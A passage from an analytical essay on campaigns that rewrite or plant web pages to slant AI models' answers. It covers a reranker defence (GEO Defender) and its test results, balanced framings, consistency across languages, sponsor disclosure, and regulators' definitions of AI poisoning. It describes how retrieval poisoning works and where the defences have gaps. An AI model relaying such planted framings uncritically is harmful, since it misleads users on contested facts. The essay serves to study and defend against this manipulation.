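If a page's probability falls from 40% to 10%, r is log 0.25, or about −1.4. Training pushes r for the rewritten page below r for the two ordinary pages, and keeps r similar for those two so that the add-on does not raise one relative to the other.

Some rewritten pages still get through, so the assistant also receives written advice about using sources. A language model wrote this advice after comparing successful answers with answers that had relied on a rewritten page or neglected good pages. The method doesn't change the assistant's weights, so it also works with models that a search company rents.

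The researchers built the defence from 36 examples covering three published rewriting methods. They tested it on 616 others, covering those three methods and four new ones. Each test had nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. The table gives averages for five assistant models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares the models' use of ordinary pages with their use of them in a run with no rewritten pages.

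| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Removing pages with statistically unusual text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| A fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The fixed warning helped GPT-5.5 most, cutting its use of the rewritten page from 45% to 36%. But its use of ordinary pages also fell, from 90% to 72%, so the warning had partly just reduced its use of all sources. For the same model, the adjusted reranker alone cut use of the rewritten page to 10% and kept use of ordinary pages at 99%. Adding the written advice halved the remaining use of the rewritten page but lowered use of ordinary pages to 87%. A search company that cares most about complete answers might reasonably use the reranker alone.

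GEO Defender removes the advantage a page gains from rewriting, but it does not change the page's framing. In training, the original page counts as a good source even though it makes the same case as the rewritten one. If the water board hired a firm to polish its page about the flood, the system would demote the polished version but not the plain one, in which the board blames the flood just as firmly.

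The reranker would also demote a hospital's accurate advice if the hospital had hired the same firm. Li and colleagues note that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism, and a reranker can't detect intent. Their tests don't cover a campaign that gets five pages into the top ten, or one that rewrites its pages to evade this defence.

### Several framings in one answer

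An assistant can settle on one explanation or set out several and say who holds each, however slanted the pages it has read. If it set out several for Aldmoor, it would describe how the bridge failed, then say that the auditor criticises the postponed inspections, engineers criticise the design, and the water board blames the flood.

Giving competing framings equal space limits how much a campaign can gain. Suppose a campaign has made the flood the explanation in 65% of single-framing answers. Giving three framings equal space in every answer would cut the flood's share of what people read to a third. But if the flood had appeared in only 15% of single-framing answers, equal space would more than double its share. Equal space therefore protects against a captured default, but it can also give weak explanations more attention than they would otherwise get.

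Presenting a range of perspectives can create false balance. Carl Miller, who led the Demos research, told Nilsson-Julien that the models treated lurid claims such as the one about corpses "as being legitimate parts of a debate". In the same article, someone familiar with Anthropic said that Claude presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That policy suits the water board's account, which is true but incomplete, though applying it to the claim about corpses would be a serious mistake.

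The objection is decisive against including false claims, but much weaker against including true accounts that emphasise different causes. The claim that the council never inspected the bridge contradicts the records, so an assistant should reject it no matter who makes it. The crack and the flood both contributed to the collapse, so leaving out either would mislead. The space each gets should depend on the evidence for its importance rather than on how many pages promote it.

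Many disputes mix questions of fact with questions of interpretation. Whether NATO broke a promise not to expand depends partly on what officials said, which documents can show, and partly on what counts as a promise. An assistant can state what the documents show and present competing views only on what counts as a promise.

This approach still gives campaigns a reason to plant their framings, because a single mention can make a settled matter look disputed, as some chatbots' answers did with Pravda's stories. Naming the publisher and its sponsor reduces the damage by showing readers who is promoting the competing account. The social-media experiment by Velez and colleagues showed that balance can also affect readers' opinions. The drawback is that answers become longer, and many people who only wanted to know why a bridge fell will not finish them.

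### Agreement across languages

A developer could train its assistant to give the same answers in Chinese and English, but the answers in either language can shift toward those in the other. Suppose 80% of an assistant's Chinese answers and 40% of its English ones adopt the Chinese government's definition of democracy. Training that brings both to 60% removes the gap, but it makes the definition more common in English and leaves it the most common one in Chinese.

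Making answers consistent across languages would also remove one of the few signs of influence that outsiders can measure. Waight and colleagues could see the link with press freedom only because answers differed between languages. Without that difference, an auditor who compared only languages would find nothing wrong, even if the answers in both languages still relied on the same text. The old preference might also remain in the weights, as it partly did when Liu, Xu and colleagues reversed models' political leanings.

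Some answers should differ between languages. Vaccination schedules, for example, vary between countries, and models already give the American one too often. A better target is for answers to agree across languages on facts that do not depend on the country, with each language's answers checked separately against institutions' published accounts.

### Disclosure and the rules on manipulation

An assistant may drop the label that the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires on a foreign agent's page, especially when the label is at the foot. Hanover Institute's *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026), one of the reports on file with the Justice Department, opens with its main result, that only one of three supposed causes of antisemitism on campus correlates with the number of incidents at 20 universities. An assistant that retrieves this opening paragraph gets what looks like an ordinary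 research finding. Common Dreams, citing Drop Site's investigation, reports that chatbots often cite Clock Tower X's sites without identifying them as part of an Israeli influence operation.

A search company could record who sponsors each site instead of relying on the text of individual pages. The American register of foreign agents is public, so the list would be easy to build. But it would cover only those who register, so a law-abiding contractor's site would carry a warning while a covert network like Pravda would look independent. The company would also need lists from investigators, which involve more judgment.

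Rules against manipulating AI answers are recent and mostly cover the methods used. Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates this clarification to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules and adds no new ones. Google can remove a page for using deceptive methods, but a carefully written page can be one-sided without using them.

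OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Such a ban makes propaganda harder to produce, but it does not remove what the operators have already published, and they can switch to an open model that nobody can ban them from using.

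China is treating AI poisoning as a regulatory matter. At its consumer rights gala in March, the state broadcaster showed its investigation into companies that fabricated promotional content to influence AI answers (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that the country's internet regulator then included data poisoning in a four-month campaign against AI abuses.

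### Who decides what counts as planted

Invented product reviews are a real problem, and Chinese consumers may well benefit from the government's campaign against them. But text scripted by the same government appears throughout Chinese training data. A regulator that can define poisoning could exempt official news and treat criticism of it as poisoning.

Democracies face a milder version of this conflict. Ukrainian government bodies keep lists of media with clear ties to the Kremlin, and civil society groups publish "white lists" of channels they consider accurate, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). A country under attack has good reasons to make such lists, but an AI company that adopted them would be applying one side's judgment to users everywhere, including on questions where Ukraine's government has its own interests.

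Private experts have interests too. flyingpenguin objects to Demos's call for blocklists and points out that the report's funder helped design the duty of care in Britain's Online Safety Act, a duty the report's argument would extend to language models. This is a reason not to let the people who propose a blocklist also decide what goes on it, though it doesn't make Demos's figures wrong.

Doing nothing also favours some sources over others. EU DisinfoLab, summarising a study by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, describes a "hidden editorial choice" of sources behind every AI news answer. Without intervention, that choice favours publishers that produce the most, keep their pages free to read and hire the best optimisers.

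A workable rule would be based on how someone published a framing, not on its merits. An investigator can document a hidden sponsor, an impersonated newspaper or one source made to look like many without deciding who is right about the war in Ukraine. The Foundation to Battle Injustice would fail such a test. The Hanover Institute is a harder case, because it looks like a research institute but names its distributor. Open state media would pass, so the rule would miss most of the hostile sources that the StratCom study found in Russian-language answers. It could also catch dissidents who publish under false names for their own safety, so someone would have to grant exceptions.

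A planted framing may still be correct. Floodwater did wash the gravel from under the Aldmoor pier, even if the press office had something to gain by saying so. Proof that forty articles came from one press release is a good reason to count them as one source and name the press office, but not to delete them all. Developers could also publish their blocklists, with the reason for each entry and a way to appeal. Propagandists would then know which sites to abandon, but outsiders could check whether a company was removing deception or only views it disliked.
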